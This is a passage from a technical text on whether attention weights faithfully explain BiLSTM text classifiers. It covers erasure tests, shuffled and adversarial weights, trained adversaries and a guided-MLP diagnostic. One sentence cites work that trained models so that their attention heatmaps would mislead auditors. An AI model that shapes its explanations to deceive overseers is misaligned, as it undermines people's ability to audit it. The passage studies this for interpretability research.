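A test that starts with the highest weights avoids the problem of the long tail. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, designed one that deletes hidden states from the weighted average instead of words from the text. They set a chosen attention weight to zero and renormalised the others to sum to 1. For example, removing the first of three weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 leaves 0.6 and 0.4. Without renormalising, the attention output would shrink towards zero in a way that never occurred in training. They then checked whether the model's decision, its most probable class, had changed.

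This test is easier to pass than Jain and Wallace's comparison because it requires only that attention rank the hidden states correctly, regardless of which words those states represent.

Serrano and Smith used four datasets of Yahoo Answers questions and IMDb, Amazon and Yelp reviews, each with five or ten classes. Some of their models followed the hierarchical network of Yang and colleagues, and in these they tested only the attention over sentences. Others were flat networks with a single attention layer over all the words. They built each kind in three versions, with a recurrent encoder, a convolutional encoder that mixes each word with at most two neighbours on either side, or no encoder.

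Serrano and Smith first compared erasing the highest attention weight with erasing another chosen at random. Erasing the highest nearly always changed the output probabilities more, and in most of the exceptions the two weights were nearly equal. But the difference in effect was often tiny, even when the highest weight exceeded the other by 0.4. In the hierarchical networks with recurrent encoders, neither erasure changed the decision in 84% to 90% of documents, so erasing the highest weight changed it in at most 16%. This surprised Serrano and Smith because these networks usually spread their attention over ten or fewer sentences. Repetition may be part of the reason, since a question about sport may mention sport in several sentences, any of which is enough to classify it.

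Next, they removed hidden states one after another, from the top of a ranking down, until the decision flipped. A good ranking should need few removals. They compared four rankings:

- a random order
- attention weights, from highest to lowest
- the gradient of the winning class's probability with respect to each attention weight
- that gradient multiplied by the attention weight

Ranking by attention usually took fewer removals to flip the model's decision than a random order did, but often took more than the two gradient-based rankings. In ten of the 16 models with encoders, the plain gradient needed fewer removals than attention on more than half of the test documents. In all 16, the documents where the gradient needed fewer removals outnumbered those where attention did by at least 1.6 to 1.

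The likely reason is that an attention weight does not show which class a position favours. The output layer of these models is linear up to the final softmax, so the gradient with respect to a weight depends on how strongly the hidden state at that position favours the winning class over the others. Multiplying the gradient by the weight gives a quantity similar to α_t (θ · h_t), each position's contribution in the two-class model. A hidden state with a large weight may favour a losing class, and removing it makes the original decision more secure. The attention ranking removes such states early, while the gradient rankings leave them until late. Serrano and Smith acknowledged that high weights might mark positions that push towards any class, which their test would not count as a success.

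The weights were still useful. When Serrano and Smith removed only the top-ranked item, ranking by the gradient alone flipped fewer decisions than ranking by attention in 14 of their 24 models, while ranking by the product of gradient and attention flipped more than attention in all 24. The gradient alone doesn't account for how much weight a hidden state received, so the item it ranks highest may have contributed almost nothing to the average. Serrano and Smith concluded that attention is a noisy indicator of importance and "by no means a fail-safe" one.

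### Testing the mixing hypothesis

The same experiments are relevant to the mixing hypothesis because the encoders differ in how much context they add. In flat networks with recurrent encoders, flipping a decision often required removing a large share of the hundreds of hidden states. Far fewer removals were enough in networks with convolutional encoders, and fewer still in networks with no encoder. Serrano and Smith took this as evidence that a recurrent encoder spreads the information from a few words across many hidden states.

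Without an encoder, the attention ranking was about as good as the gradient ranking or better, although the product was still often the most efficient. But the flat networks lost between 3 and 6 percentage points of accuracy without the context an encoder provides.

Mohankumar and colleagues tried to keep the recurrent encoder and change its hidden states. They first measured how similar the states were, using conicity, the average cosine between each hidden state and the mean of all the hidden states in the text:

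conicity = (1/T) Σ_t cos(h_t, h̄)

Here h̄ is the mean. The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Ordinary LSTMs had a conicity between 0.43 and 0.77, compared with 0.02 to 0.30 for randomly oriented vectors. If all hidden states point in nearly the same direction, very different attention weights give similar averages, so the weights carry little information about the decision. The earlier two-word example, in which θ · h_t was −4.6 at both positions, is an extreme case.

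Two modified LSTMs make the hidden states more distinct. The Orthogonal LSTM removes the part of each new hidden state that points along the mean of the previous ones. The Diversity LSTM has an ordinary structure, but its training objective includes a penalty for high conicity, so training balances distinct states against correct answers. On IMDb, the penalty reduced conicity from 0.69 to 0.08, while accuracy fell only from 89.5% to 88.5%.

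Mohankumar and colleagues then repeated the erasure test. On several datasets, decisions flipped much sooner in both new models than in the ordinary LSTM. The Pearson correlation between attention and gradients rose from 0.71 to 0.83 on SST and from 0.72 to 0.96 on 20 Newsgroups, though it fell from 0.58 to 0.51 on SNLI. The heatmaps also became more plausible. On Yelp reviews, where punctuation makes up 11% of the tokens, the ordinary LSTM gave punctuation 28.6% of its attention and the Diversity LSTM gave it 3.1%.

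These results fit the hypothesis, but the penalty may have made attention more informative on SST partly by reducing the model's use of context. The Diversity LSTM scored 79.95% there, slightly below the 80.05% of a context-free MLP with attention and nearly two points below the ordinary LSTM. Reduced use of context cannot be the whole explanation, because on the simplest question-answering task the Diversity LSTM scored 100% and the MLP only 42%. Conicity also measures only how similar hidden states are, so even states at right angles to one another could represent words other than their own.

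Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, worked on the link between word and hidden state directly. They suspected that classification training gives a BiLSTM no reason to preserve individual words, since all it has to produce is the class of the text. One of their remedies, called tying, adds a penalty proportional to the average squared distance between each hidden state and its word's embedding:

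penalty = (δ/T) Σ_t ‖h_t − e_t‖²

The number δ sets the strength of the penalty. Another remedy is to train the encoder on a second task, predicting randomly masked words. A simpler remedy is to concatenate each word's embedding with its hidden state.

To measure how strongly each position indicated the class, they passed every hidden state through the output layer on its own, as if it had received all the attention. Ideally for heatmaps, a neutral word would give a probability near 0.5. In the ordinary model with additive attention, positions in correctly classified AG News articles gave the correct class an average probability of 0.887, so the hidden states at words such as "the" must often have already indicated the class. Tying lowered the average to 0.615, while F1 fell only from 95.9% to 95.0%.

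Tying also made the model depend more on how the attention weights were distributed. On SST, randomly shuffling the weights reduced F1 by 5 points in the ordinary model and 18 points in the tied one. With concatenation, the loss was 4.7 points, almost the same as in the ordinary model. This suggests that having a word's embedding available at its own position is not enough to increase this dependence, because the output layer can still use the sentence-level information that the rest of the hidden state shares with other positions.

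Tutek and Šnajder also estimated mutual information, which measures how much information a hidden state carries about its word's embedding. Among the five datasets they reported it for, the ordinary model's score was lowest on 20 Newsgroups, at 1.57 for frequent words, and highest on Anemia, at 3.71. Jain and Wallace also found by far the weakest agreement between attention and gradients on 20 Newsgroups. This match is what the mixing hypothesis predicts, but with only five datasets and separately trained models, it does not establish a pattern.

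Tutek and Šnajder did not compare attention with gradients or leave-one-out scores in their modified models. They found evidence that the weights mattered more to the prediction, but not that the weights marked the right words. They said that their changes were not enough to make attention a reliable explanation, and that settling the question would require texts in which people had marked the relevant words.

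### An erasure test from 2026

Researchers still use erasure to defend new attention models. Joshi and Hauskrecht (2026), in *CVTA*, built a network that forecasts irregular measurements, such as intensive-care patients' heart rate and blood tests. Its attention weights apply to variables instead of words. Following Serrano and Smith, they set the three highest weights for each forecast to zero, renormalised the rest and measured the change in mean squared error. They then repeated the test with the three lowest.

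On PhysioNet, a public set of intensive-care records, removing the three inputs with the highest attention weights raised the error by 0.0417, a large increase for a model whose normal error was about 0.002. Removing the three with the lowest weights lowered it by about 0.00001. Joshi and Hauskrecht concluded that the weights were faithful to the predictions.

Joshi and Hauskrecht's result shows that the highest weights matter far more than the lowest, which is an easy test to pass. Serrano and Smith's recurrent models depended more on the input with the highest weight than on a random one, yet gradients still gave a better full ranking of the inputs than attention did. Joshi and Hauskrecht did not try a random or gradient-based ranking. Their model is also a favourable case for attention, because each vector in the average encodes the recent history of a single variable, before it is mixed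 with the others.

### Why not use the other measures instead?

In *The elephant in the interpretability room*, Bastings and Filippova (2020) argued that if attention has to agree with gradients to count as an explanation, a developer could simply use the gradients. They observed that most papers in the debate were about finding which words mattered most, usually for a developer who needs a faithful answer. For that purpose, they saw no good reason to prefer attention to saliency methods, such as gradients, which score each input word by its effect on a particular prediction. Saliency methods typically follow the whole computation from the word embeddings to the output, while attention weights describe one step in the middle, after the encoder may have mixed information from different words. Convenience isn't much of a reason to prefer attention either, since a gradient takes one line of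 code and one backward pass through the network.

Bastings and Filippova distinguished sensitivity from saliency. Sensitivity is how much the output changes when an input changes, while saliency is how much the actual input contributed to the output. A plain gradient measures sensitivity, and multiplying it by the word's embedding gives a measure of saliency. Jain and Wallace's g_t is the absolute value of this product, so they had already compared attention with a simple saliency method.

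Another method, integrated gradients, deals with saturation, where a model is so certain that small changes hardly affect its output. It moves from a blank input to the real one in small steps, averages the gradients at those steps and multiplies the average by the total change in the embedding. Saturation in the final sigmoid shrinks every word's gradient by the same factor, so it would not have affected Jain and Wallace's τ. But saturation inside the LSTM can affect some words' gradients more than others.

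The best reply to Bastings and Filippova starts from their own reservations, since they endorsed no particular method and noted that some saliency methods are unreliable. As noted earlier, deleting a word may change the output only because the new input is unfamiliar to the model. A list of scores for single words also cannot fully explain a model that combines words in complicated ways. Saliency methods are designed to answer the right question, but researchers still need to test each one before trusting it.

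Multiplying attention weights by the gradient can give a better measure than either alone. In Serrano and Smith's experiments, ranking by this product usually flipped decisions with the fewest removals, and in models without an encoder, attention alone did about as well as the gradient. Scores for input words don't answer questions about attention itself, such as what a particular attention head in a Transformer does. Bastings and Filippova accepted this. They also accepted that attention might be useful to people other than developers, and cited a study in which attention trained with human guidance helped people finish a task faster.

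Despite these points, their main recommendation still holds for recurrent classifiers. A developer who wants to know which words produced a prediction should start with a saliency method and check its results by erasure, because an attention heatmap doesn't show whether each word counted for or against the prediction, or how much it influenced the prediction through other positions.

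## Can different attention weights give the same prediction?

In BiLSTM classifiers, very different attention weights often give almost the same prediction. Jain and Wallace took this as evidence that attention is not a faithful explanation, because they expected different weights to produce different predictions. Unlike the agreement tests, their experiments don't rely on gradients or another outside measure of importance, which might itself be wrong. The dispute is about which alternative weights make a fair comparison.

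### Shuffling the weights

Jain and Wallace first tested random alternatives to the model's attention weights. They ran the trained model on each test text and kept its hidden states, attention weights and prediction. Then they shuffled the weights among the positions, recomputed the weighted average from the unchanged hidden states, and measured the total variation distance (TVD) between the new prediction and the original. They repeated this 100 times per text and took the median. For the film review in which "waste" stands out, the median TVD was 0.006.

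If a text's weights are nearly equal, shuffling them has little effect. Jain and Wallace therefore plotted the median change in prediction against the largest weight in each text. They found many texts in which one weight was large and shuffling still made almost no difference. In a review of 179 tokens, a random shuffle has only a 1 in 179 chance of leaving the largest weight in place, so the model was making nearly the same prediction with the largest weight on a different word.

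Diabetes was an exception. Shuffling the weights changed the prediction considerably when the model had classed a patient as diabetic, but not when it had classed the patient as non-diabetic. Jain and Wallace suggested that a few words in these records are very reliable signs of diabetes, and that the predicted probability falls when those words receive less weight.

### Why the prediction barely changes

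The table below uses the words "was a waste" from the film review. The first row gives hypothetical values of θ · h_t for the LSTM's hidden states, and the other rows give two sets of attention weights and the predictions they produce.

| | was | a | waste | Weighted sum | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| θ · h_t | −2.0 | −2.2 | −1.9 | | |
| Original weights | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 | −1.92 | 0.128 |
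| Alternative weights | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | −2.005 | 0.119 |

One heatmap highlights "waste" and the other highlights "was". The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) between the two sets of weights is 0.46, about two thirds of the maximum, but the predictions differ by only 0.009.

This happens because every hidden state already carries the negative sentiment. The BiLSTM has passed information about "waste" to the positions of "was" and "a", so the output layer gets similar evidence however the attention is distributed. No attention weights could reverse this prediction. The weights are non-negative and sum to 1, so the weighted sum always lies between the lowest and highest values of θ · h_t, which are −2.2 and −1.9 here. This keeps the probability between 0.10 and 0.13.

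Mohankumar and colleagues tested this account by repeating the shuffling experiment on their modified LSTMs, whose hidden states are less similar to one another. Shuffling changed the modified models' predictions significantly, while the ordinary LSTM's predictions barely changed on several datasets. Jain and Wallace also found that the weights mattered more in their averaging encoder, where each hidden state represents only one word.

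The sigmoid function also hides some of the effect. At a probability of 0.5, raising the weighted sum by 0.04 raises the probability by 0.01. At a probability of 0.001, the same change in probability requires raising the sum by 2.4, from −6.9 to −4.5. A small TVD on a confident prediction therefore means the answer stayed the same, but the evidence behind it may have become much weaker.

### Searching for the most different weights

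Jain and Wallace also searched for adversarial attention weights, which differ as much as possible from the original weights while leaving the prediction nearly unchanged. They limited the total variation distance (TVD) between the two predictions to ε, which was 0.01 for text classification and 0.05 for question answering. The limit was higher for question answering because small changes across many possible answers can add up to a comparatively large TVD.

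For each text, the search looked for k sets of weights at once and tried to maximise

Σ_i JSD(α⁽ⁱ⁾, α) + (1 / (k(k − 1))) Σ_{i<j} JSD(α⁽ⁱ⁾, α⁽ʲ⁾)

Here α is the original set of weights and α⁽ⁱ⁾ is the i-th alternative. The left-hand sum increases as the alternatives get farther from the original, and the right-hand sum increases as they get farther from one another. The search added a heavy penalty when the change in the prediction exceeded ε, rather than enforcing the limit strictly. Jain and Wallace then counted only the alternatives that had stayed within the limit and recorded the largest JSD among them.

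For many texts, the divergence was close to the maximum of 0.69, so the two heatmaps shared almost no highlighted words. Successful alternatives were slightly harder to find for texts with one dominant weight, but Jain and Wallace found some in every dataset. Positive Diabetes predictions were again the exception, with much lower divergences.

Finding different weights that give the same prediction is weaker evidence that the weights don't matter than finding that random shuffles leave the prediction unchanged, because such alternatives can exist even when the weights matter a great deal. Suppose a text has four words, and θ · h_t is −4, 0, −2 and −2. Weights of 0.49, 0.49, 0.01 and 0.01 give a sum of −2. Reversing them to 0.01, 0.01, 0.49 and 0.49 also gives exactly −2, although the JSD between the two sets is 0.60. But the hidden states are far from interchangeable, since two thirds of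 random shuffles would move the probability from 0.12 to either 0.05 or 0.26.

Adversarial weights are easier to find for longer texts, because more sets of weights give the same weighted sum. The shuffled weights are therefore better evidence that the hidden states are alike, while the adversarial weights mainly show that other heatmaps are compatible with the same prediction. Serrano and Smith described Jain and Wallace's standard as stricter than their own erasure test, because it requires attention to be a complete explanation of the decision.

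### Were the alternative weights a fair test?

Wiegreffe and Pinter objected that attention weights depend on the rest of the model, because the layer that produces them is trained together with it. Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from that layer and substituted adversarial ones. The model might never produce those weights for any text, in which case a user would never see a heatmap of them. Jain and Wallace partly agreed, noting that the attention layer might score the substituted weights as unlikely.

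Wiegreffe and Pinter also objected that Jain and Wallace searched for adversarial weights separately for each text. Such a search can highlight "was" in one review and a comma in the next, with no rule connecting the two choices, whereas a real attention layer applies the same parameters to every text. Wiegreffe and Pinter argued that Jain and Wallace had found adversarial weights but not an adversarial model, and so could not treat the adversarial heatmaps as equally good explanations.

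They noticed a further weakness in the question-answering examples, where the adversarial weights tended to select another occurrence of the correct word. One of Jain and Wallace's examples asks where Sandra is, and the text says that both John and Sandra travelled to the garden. A model can answer "garden" from either sentence, so the heatmap can change while the answer still comes from the same word.

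These objections are strong reasons not to call an adversarial heatmap an alternative explanation, but they matter less if the changed weights are used as an intervention, since an experimenter can learn what a prediction depends on by altering a part in ways that would not happen naturally. Such interventions can be hard to interpret because later layers may react unpredictably to unfamiliar inputs. In this classifier, only a linear output layer and a sigmoid come after the attention layer, so the effect of any new weights can be calculated directly from the values of θ · h_t. Jain and Wallace's experiments therefore show how little many predictions depend on the weights once the hidden states are fixed, but not how easily a trained model could come to produce a different heatmap.

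### Does the classifier need attention at all?

Before addressing that question, Wiegreffe and Pinter checked whether attention was useful on these tasks. They trained a version of the classifier with uniform attention weights, so that every hidden state counted equally, and compared its F1 score with the base model's.

| Dataset | F1 with learned weights | F1 with uniform weights |
|---|---|---|
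| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.899 |
| IMDb | 0.902 | 0.879 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.822 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.942 | 0.934 |
| AG News | 0.964 | 0.960 |

Learned attention helped most on Diabetes and hardly at all on the two news datasets. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it" and dropped both news datasets from their later tests. They kept SST as a borderline case.

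This control identifies tasks on which attention adds little, but a trained model may still use attention that the task doesn't require. *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks* (Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2019) tested both by imposing uniform weights either throughout training and testing or only during testing. On IMDb, a model trained and tested with uniform weights was only 0.8 percentage points less accurate than one with learned weights. Replacing learned weights with uniform ones after training lowered accuracy by 6.3 points, because the other layers had adapted to the learned weights even though the task barely required them.

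On AG News, the loss was small either way, at 0.1 and 0.7 points. Wiegreffe and Pinter used results of this kind to argue that shuffled or adversarial weights on such datasets are not evidence against attention in general. That is reasonable, but if a news classifier performs equally well with every weight the same, the heatmaps a developer shows users are a poor guide to what produced its answers.

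### How much do weights vary between training runs?

Attention weights also differ between models trained without any attempt to manipulate them. Training starts from random parameter values, which depend on a number called the random seed. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight models with different seeds and otherwise identical settings, then measured how far their attention weights diverged from the base model's. They compared this normal variation with the divergence of Jain and Wallace's adversarial weights.

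On SST, the attention weights were surprisingly stable across random seeds, so the adversarial weights were unusual. On Diabetes, the weights for negative cases varied widely across seeds even without adversarial training, so Wiegreffe and Pinter found the large adversarial divergences for those cases less impressive.

If retraining a model with a different random seed changes which words it highlights in a patient's record but not its prediction, a doctor can't tell which heatmap to believe. Both heatmaps could still be faithful if the two models rely on different words.

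In *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed*, Madhyastha and Jain (2019) trained BiLSTM and convolutional classifiers with ten seeds each, on mostly the same datasets, and compared the 20% of words that received the most attention in each text. On average, 40% to 60% of these words differed between seeds. The results were especially unstable on the Diabetes dataset, and the BiLSTMs varied more than the convolutional networks. In one example, two sentiment classifiers were both correct and highly confident, but their heatmaps highlighted completely different words.

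Madhyastha and Jain then tested whether two other kinds of explanation, gradients and LIME, also varied across seeds. LIME alters a text repeatedly and fits a simple linear model to the classifier's responses. Both varied in a similar way to attention, so the models themselves may have relied on different words, in which case the variation is not a fault specific to attention. Madhyastha and Jain treated it as a fault in training and reduced it by averaging the model's parameters over successive training steps. This made the attention weights considerably more consistent, with little change in accuracy.

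Researchers also disagree about SST. *SEAT* (2022), which proposes a more stable form of attention, reports that ordinary attention weights on SST diverged strongly between seeds for some sentences, and so calls ordinary attention unstable. Wiegreffe and Pinter had called the same dataset robust. The results are compatible if most sentences keep similar weights and a minority do not, since *SEAT* bases its judgement on the long tail of the distribution.

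### Training a whole model to disagree

To meet their own objections, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a complete adversary. This model has its own LSTM, attention layer and output layer. It learns to imitate the base model's predictions while giving different attention weights, and it must do so with one set of parameters for every text. Its loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, is

loss = TVD(ŷ_a, ŷ_b) − λ KL(α_a ‖ α_b)

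The subscripts a and b stand for the adversary and the base model. The TVD term penalises the adversary for making different predictions from the base model, and the KL term rewards it for using different attention weights. The number λ controls how much the KL term counts relative to the TVD term. At λ = 0.0008, an increase of 1 in the KL divergence offsets an increase of 0.0008 in TVD. The loss doesn't include the correct class of a text, so the adversary can classify well only by imitating the base model.

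Wiegreffe and Pinter tried many values of λ. For each dataset, they reported the adversary with the best F1 among those with an average JSD above 0.4. The table also includes the TVD at λ = 0, where the adversary was trained only to imitate the base model's predictions, with no reward for different weights.

| Dataset | λ | Base model F1 | Adversary F1 | Average JSD | Average TVD | Average TVD at λ = 0 |
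|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.0002 | 0.775 | 0.775 | 0.409 | 0.015 | 0.012 |
| Anemia | 0.0005 | 0.938 | 0.942 | 0.481 | 0.017 | 0.008 |
| SST | 0.000525 | 0.831 | 0.823 | 0.514 | 0.036 | 0.032 |
| IMDb | 0.0008 | 0.902 | 0.906 | 0.405 | 0.014 | 0.011 |

All four adversaries classified about as well as the base model with substantially different weights. Most of their disagreement with the base model's predictions was already present at λ = 0, where they were trained only to imitate those predictions. On SST, the TVD was only 0.004 higher at an average JSD of 0.514 than at λ = 0. The SST figures may make the adversary look slightly better than it is, because Wiegreffe and Pinter chose its stopping point by its loss on the test set.

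On IMDb, a slightly larger λ of 0.001 moved the weights further, to a near-maximum average JSD of 0.615, with an F1 of 0.905. On Diabetes, the weights were much harder to change without hurting performance. When the JSD reached 0.646, F1 fell to 0.690, below the 0.706 of the model with uniform weights.

Adversarial training was necessary to get weights this different. At λ = 0, where models learned only to imitate the base model's predictions, their attention was also similar to the base model's, with an average JSD of only 0.04 to 0.10 across the four datasets. This suggests that training favours certain weights even though others would give similar predictions.

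Wiegreffe and Pinter plotted the prediction difference against the attention divergence for every value of λ. In their conference talk, they explained that a curve that rises quickly supports attention as a faithful explanation, because even a modest change in the weights makes the adversary's predictions differ from the base model's. A curve that stays low and rises late is evidence against it. Most of their curves rose late, and they conceded that this supports the claim that "attention scores are easily manipulable". On SST, a model with uniform weights did even better than the adversary at keeping predictions close to the base model's while using different weights.

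Wiegreffe and Pinter argued that Jain and Wallace had exaggerated how far attention can change without changing the prediction. Jain and Wallace's searches, run separately for each example, changed predictions much less than a trained adversary did at the same attention divergence. On IMDb, an adversary whose attention diverged by 0.691 (JSD) changed predictions by 0.038 (TVD), while Jain and Wallace's searches reached similar divergences within their TVD limit of 0.01. All the models gave a review containing the phrase "brilliant and moving performances by tom and peter finch" a probability above 0.998 of being positive. Jain and Wallace's method moved all the attention to a single arbitrary word, but the trained adversary still gave several words more than 0.1 each.

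When Wiegreffe and Pinter separated the results by class, positive Diabetes cases were the hardest to manipulate. The curve for these cases rose early, as it should if the weights matter. This agrees with the exception Jain and Wallace had found using a different method.

### What each side can claim

Shuffling the attention weights keeps one model's hidden states fixed and measures how much its output depends on the weights. The trained adversary is a separate model, so its heatmap and the base model's may both be accurate. But it shows that two classifiers can agree on nearly every review and have very different heatmaps, so the prediction alone gives no reason to believe one heatmap over the other.

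Jain and Wallace can therefore claim that, in most of these BiLSTM classifiers, a large weight on a word does not show that the model needed to emphasise it. The trained adversaries strengthen their case by answering the objection that no real model would produce the alternative weights. *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (2019) took the idea further by training models to produce attention weights that could mislead someone auditing them.

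Wiegreffe and Pinter have grounds to claim that the extent of the problem depends on the dataset and even on the class, and that a test on unconstrained weights overstates it. They also found that a context-free MLP usually performed much worse when guided by adversarial weights than by the base model's weights, which is evidence that the original weights contain information the adversarial ones lack. But they had listed resistance to manipulation as a requirement for a faithful explanation, and attention on SST and IMDb doesn't meet it. In *Explaining machine learning models for natural language* (2020), they therefore advised researchers to test attention for each task and dataset, though they still held that alternative weights were not necessarily as common as others had claimed.

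### One text or two

Most of the datasets in this dispute are for classifying single texts. Vashishth and colleagues argued that attention plays an unusually small role in single-text tasks, which they compared with tasks where the model must relate one text to another. In natural language inference, for example, the model predicts whether a premise supports a hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither.

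With a single text, they argued, attention works as a gate. A gated layer multiplies each input by a number that it computes from the same input:

output = f(X) ⊙ σ(g(X))

The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and σ keeps each gate value between 0 and 1. The attention layer has this form if f leaves the hidden states unchanged, g computes the attention scores, and a softmax replaces σ. Each score then depends only on the hidden state it scales. With two texts, each score also depends on the other text, so the comparison with a gate no longer holds.

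Vashishth and colleagues inferred that weights in single-text tasks do not reflect a model's reasoning. That doesn't follow from the formula, because a reader could learn a good deal from a gate that shut out every word except "waste". The support comes from their experiments, which replaced the learned weights with uniform, random or shuffled ones. The table gives some of their results for additive attention. The scores are accuracies, except for translation, where BLEU measures overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100.

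| Task and dataset | Normal score | Uniform in training and testing | Uniform in testing only | Shuffled in testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, SST | 83.4 | −1.0 | −0.8 | −1.7 |
| Sentiment, IMDb | 90.7 | −0.8 | −6.3 | −5.1 |
| Topic, AG News | 96.4 | −0.1 | −0.7 | −0.9 |
| Inference, SNLI | 75.7 | −41.8 | −42.9 | −41.0 |
| Inference, MultiNLI | 61.1 | −26.6 | −28.7 | −27.6 |
| Question answering, CNN | 63.4 | −30.8 | −55.9 | −54.8 |
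| Translation, Multi30k (BLEU) | 31.3 | −10.4 | −29.4 | −29.7 |

The losses are far larger in the tasks with two texts, but the design of the models explains much of the gap. In the inference model, the classifier receives only a weighted average of the premise's hidden states, so the hypothesis can influence the answer only by changing the attention weights. Uniform weights remove that influence, and accuracy on SNLI falls to 33.9%, about the same as guessing among three classes. This proves that the weights carry information from the hypothesis that the model needs, but not that the most heavily weighted words in the premise are the reason for the answer.

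The translation result depends less on this feature of the design. With uniform weights, the decoder still receives an average of the source sentence and tracks the words it has already produced. A translator trained with uniform weights lost a third of its BLEU score, while one whose learned weights were removed after training could hardly translate at all. Choosing which source word to use at each step is a large part of the task, and Bahdanau and colleagues designed attention for this purpose.

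Vashishth and colleagues had people rate attention heatmaps for IMDb reviews and for questions from bAbI, a set of simple question-answering tasks. The raters found the original weights meaningful in 84% of the IMDb samples and 98.5% of the bAbI samples. Shuffling the weights made most heatmaps in both sets meaningless. The model then answered only 24% of the bAbI questions correctly, but it still classified 84% of the IMDb reviews correctly, so on IMDb it largely did not need the weights that people had found meaningful.

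Some of the IMDb heatmaps are also consistent with attention acting as a gate. In a review that called a film great but said it was too bad it wasn't available on home video, the highest weights fell on "great", "too" and "bad". The attention layer had selected words expressing both positive and negative sentiment, and the heatmap did not show which had decided the prediction.

By contrast, when Vashishth and colleagues shuffled the self-attention weights in BERT, a Transformer they had fine-tuned for these tasks, performance fell substantially even with a single text. Each attention weight in a Transformer depends on both the position receiving information and the one supplying it, so the gating argument doesn't apply. Shuffling also changes the hidden states of every later layer, whereas in the BiLSTM classifier it changes only the final average.

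## The diagnostic test: giving frozen attention weights to a simple MLP

Replacing a BiLSTM's attention weights shows how much its predictions depend on them, but not whether the words with the highest weights are good evidence for the answer. Wiegreffe and Pinter tested the latter with the guided MLP, a network that classifies the same texts but processes each word without its context. They gave it the attention weights of a trained BiLSTM and checked whether those weights helped it more than weights from other sources.

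Wiegreffe and Pinter meant the test to complement Jain and Wallace's comparison with gradients. A gradient measures how much a word matters to the BiLSTM, while the guided MLP's score measures how useful the BiLSTM's weights are to a different classifier.

### The procedure

The test has five steps:

1. Train the base model.
2. Run it on every training and test text, and save the attention weights α_1, …, α_T for each text.
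3. Build a new classifier in which a single layer replaces both the LSTM and the attention layer. It turns each word's embedding e_t into a vector m_t = tanh(U e_t + b), where U is a learned matrix and b a learned vector.
4. Train the new classifier on the correct classes, always averaging its word vectors with the saved weights: ŷ = σ(w · (α_1 m_1 + … + α_T m_T)). Training adjusts U, b and the output vector w, but never the attention weights.
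5. Run it on the test texts, again with the saved weights, and calculate F1 against the correct classes.

Word order affects this classifier only through the weights. Rearranging the words in a review and moving each weight with its word would not change the prediction. In their conference talk, Wiegreffe and Pinter called the classifier a "bag-of-word-vectors model".

They compared four sources of weights:

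- uniform weights
- weights that the MLP learns for itself, through an attention layer that scores each word from m_t alone
- the base model's weights
- the weights of a trained adversary, a second BiLSTM that imitates the base model's predictions with different attention weights

The MLP should score higher with the base model's weights than with uniform weights if the base model's weights identify words that are informative in themselves, but not if they are useful only with the base model's own hidden states. Wiegreffe and Pinter also reasoned that if an adversary's weights are a true alternative to the base model's, they should help the MLP just as much.

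### How it differs from an ordinary probe

The guided MLP takes the words of the text as input, and the saved weights only control how much each word counts. Unlike an ordinary probe, the MLP receives no vectors from the BiLSTM, neither the hidden states nor the attention output.

A good score means little by itself, because the MLP can classify many texts correctly without any help from the BiLSTM. The evidence comes from comparing the MLP's scores under different guides. The MLP is also less isolated from context than its design suggests, because the BiLSTM processed the whole text before producing the weights. The weights can therefore pass on information about context, or even reveal the answer through their pattern (label leakage).

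### "Was a waste" without context

In the earlier example of the phrase "was a waste", moving most of the attention from "waste" to "was" barely changed the BiLSTM's prediction, because every hidden state carried the negative sentiment. In the MLP, the representations of "was" and "a" contain no information from "waste". Suppose "was" and "a" each have a score, w · m_t, of 0 and "waste" has a score of −3.

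| | was | a | waste | Weighted sum | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word score | 0 | 0 | −3 | | |
| Base weights | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 | −2.70 | 0.06 |
| Uniform weights | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | −1.00 | 0.27 |
| Adversarial weights | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | −0.15 | 0.46 |

The base weights give a confident negative prediction, while the adversarial weights leave the MLP close to a coin toss.

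The guide weights also affect what the MLP learns. With the standard two-class loss, training corrects a word's score in proportion to α_t (ŷ − y), where y is 1 for a positive text and 0 for a negative one. With the base weights, "waste" receives 90% of the correction from this phrase, so the MLP soon gives the word a negative score. With the adversarial weights, "waste" receives 5% and "was" receives 90%. Since "was" occurs in positive and negative reviews alike, most of its corrections cancel out.

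### Results

The table gives F1 on the positive class for each source of weights.

| Guide weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the MLP | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Base LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Trained adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

On every dataset, the base model's weights helped the MLP more than weights it learned itself, and those helped more than uniform weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter considered this consistent order their first important result.

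The differences are much larger on Diabetes than on the other datasets. There, the MLP with uniform weights scored little better than the 0.33 for always answering "positive". Text length may be part of the reason. In a discharge summary of 1,858 tokens, a word that occurs once has a uniform weight of about 0.0005, so it needs a score of 1,858 to change the weighted sum by 1. The tanh function keeps every entry of m_t between −1 and 1, which makes such scores hard to reach. A BiLSTM with uniform weights scored 0.706 on the same texts, probably because it can copy information about a decisive word into many hidden states.

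With the base model's weights, the MLP scored close to the base model. It was 0.022 lower on Diabetes, 0.007 lower on both Anemia and SST, and 0.003 higher on IMDb. It also outscored the BiLSTM with uniform weights on all four datasets, though only by 0.002 on SST. Wiegreffe and Pinter took this to suggest that, for these datasets, the attention module matters more than the architecture that processes the words.

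That comparison favours the guided MLP, because its attention weights came from a BiLSTM. The MLP that learned its own weights is a fairer test, since it involves no LSTM. It outscored the uniform-weights BiLSTM on Anemia and IMDb but fell slightly behind it on Diabetes and SST.

### How large are the gains?

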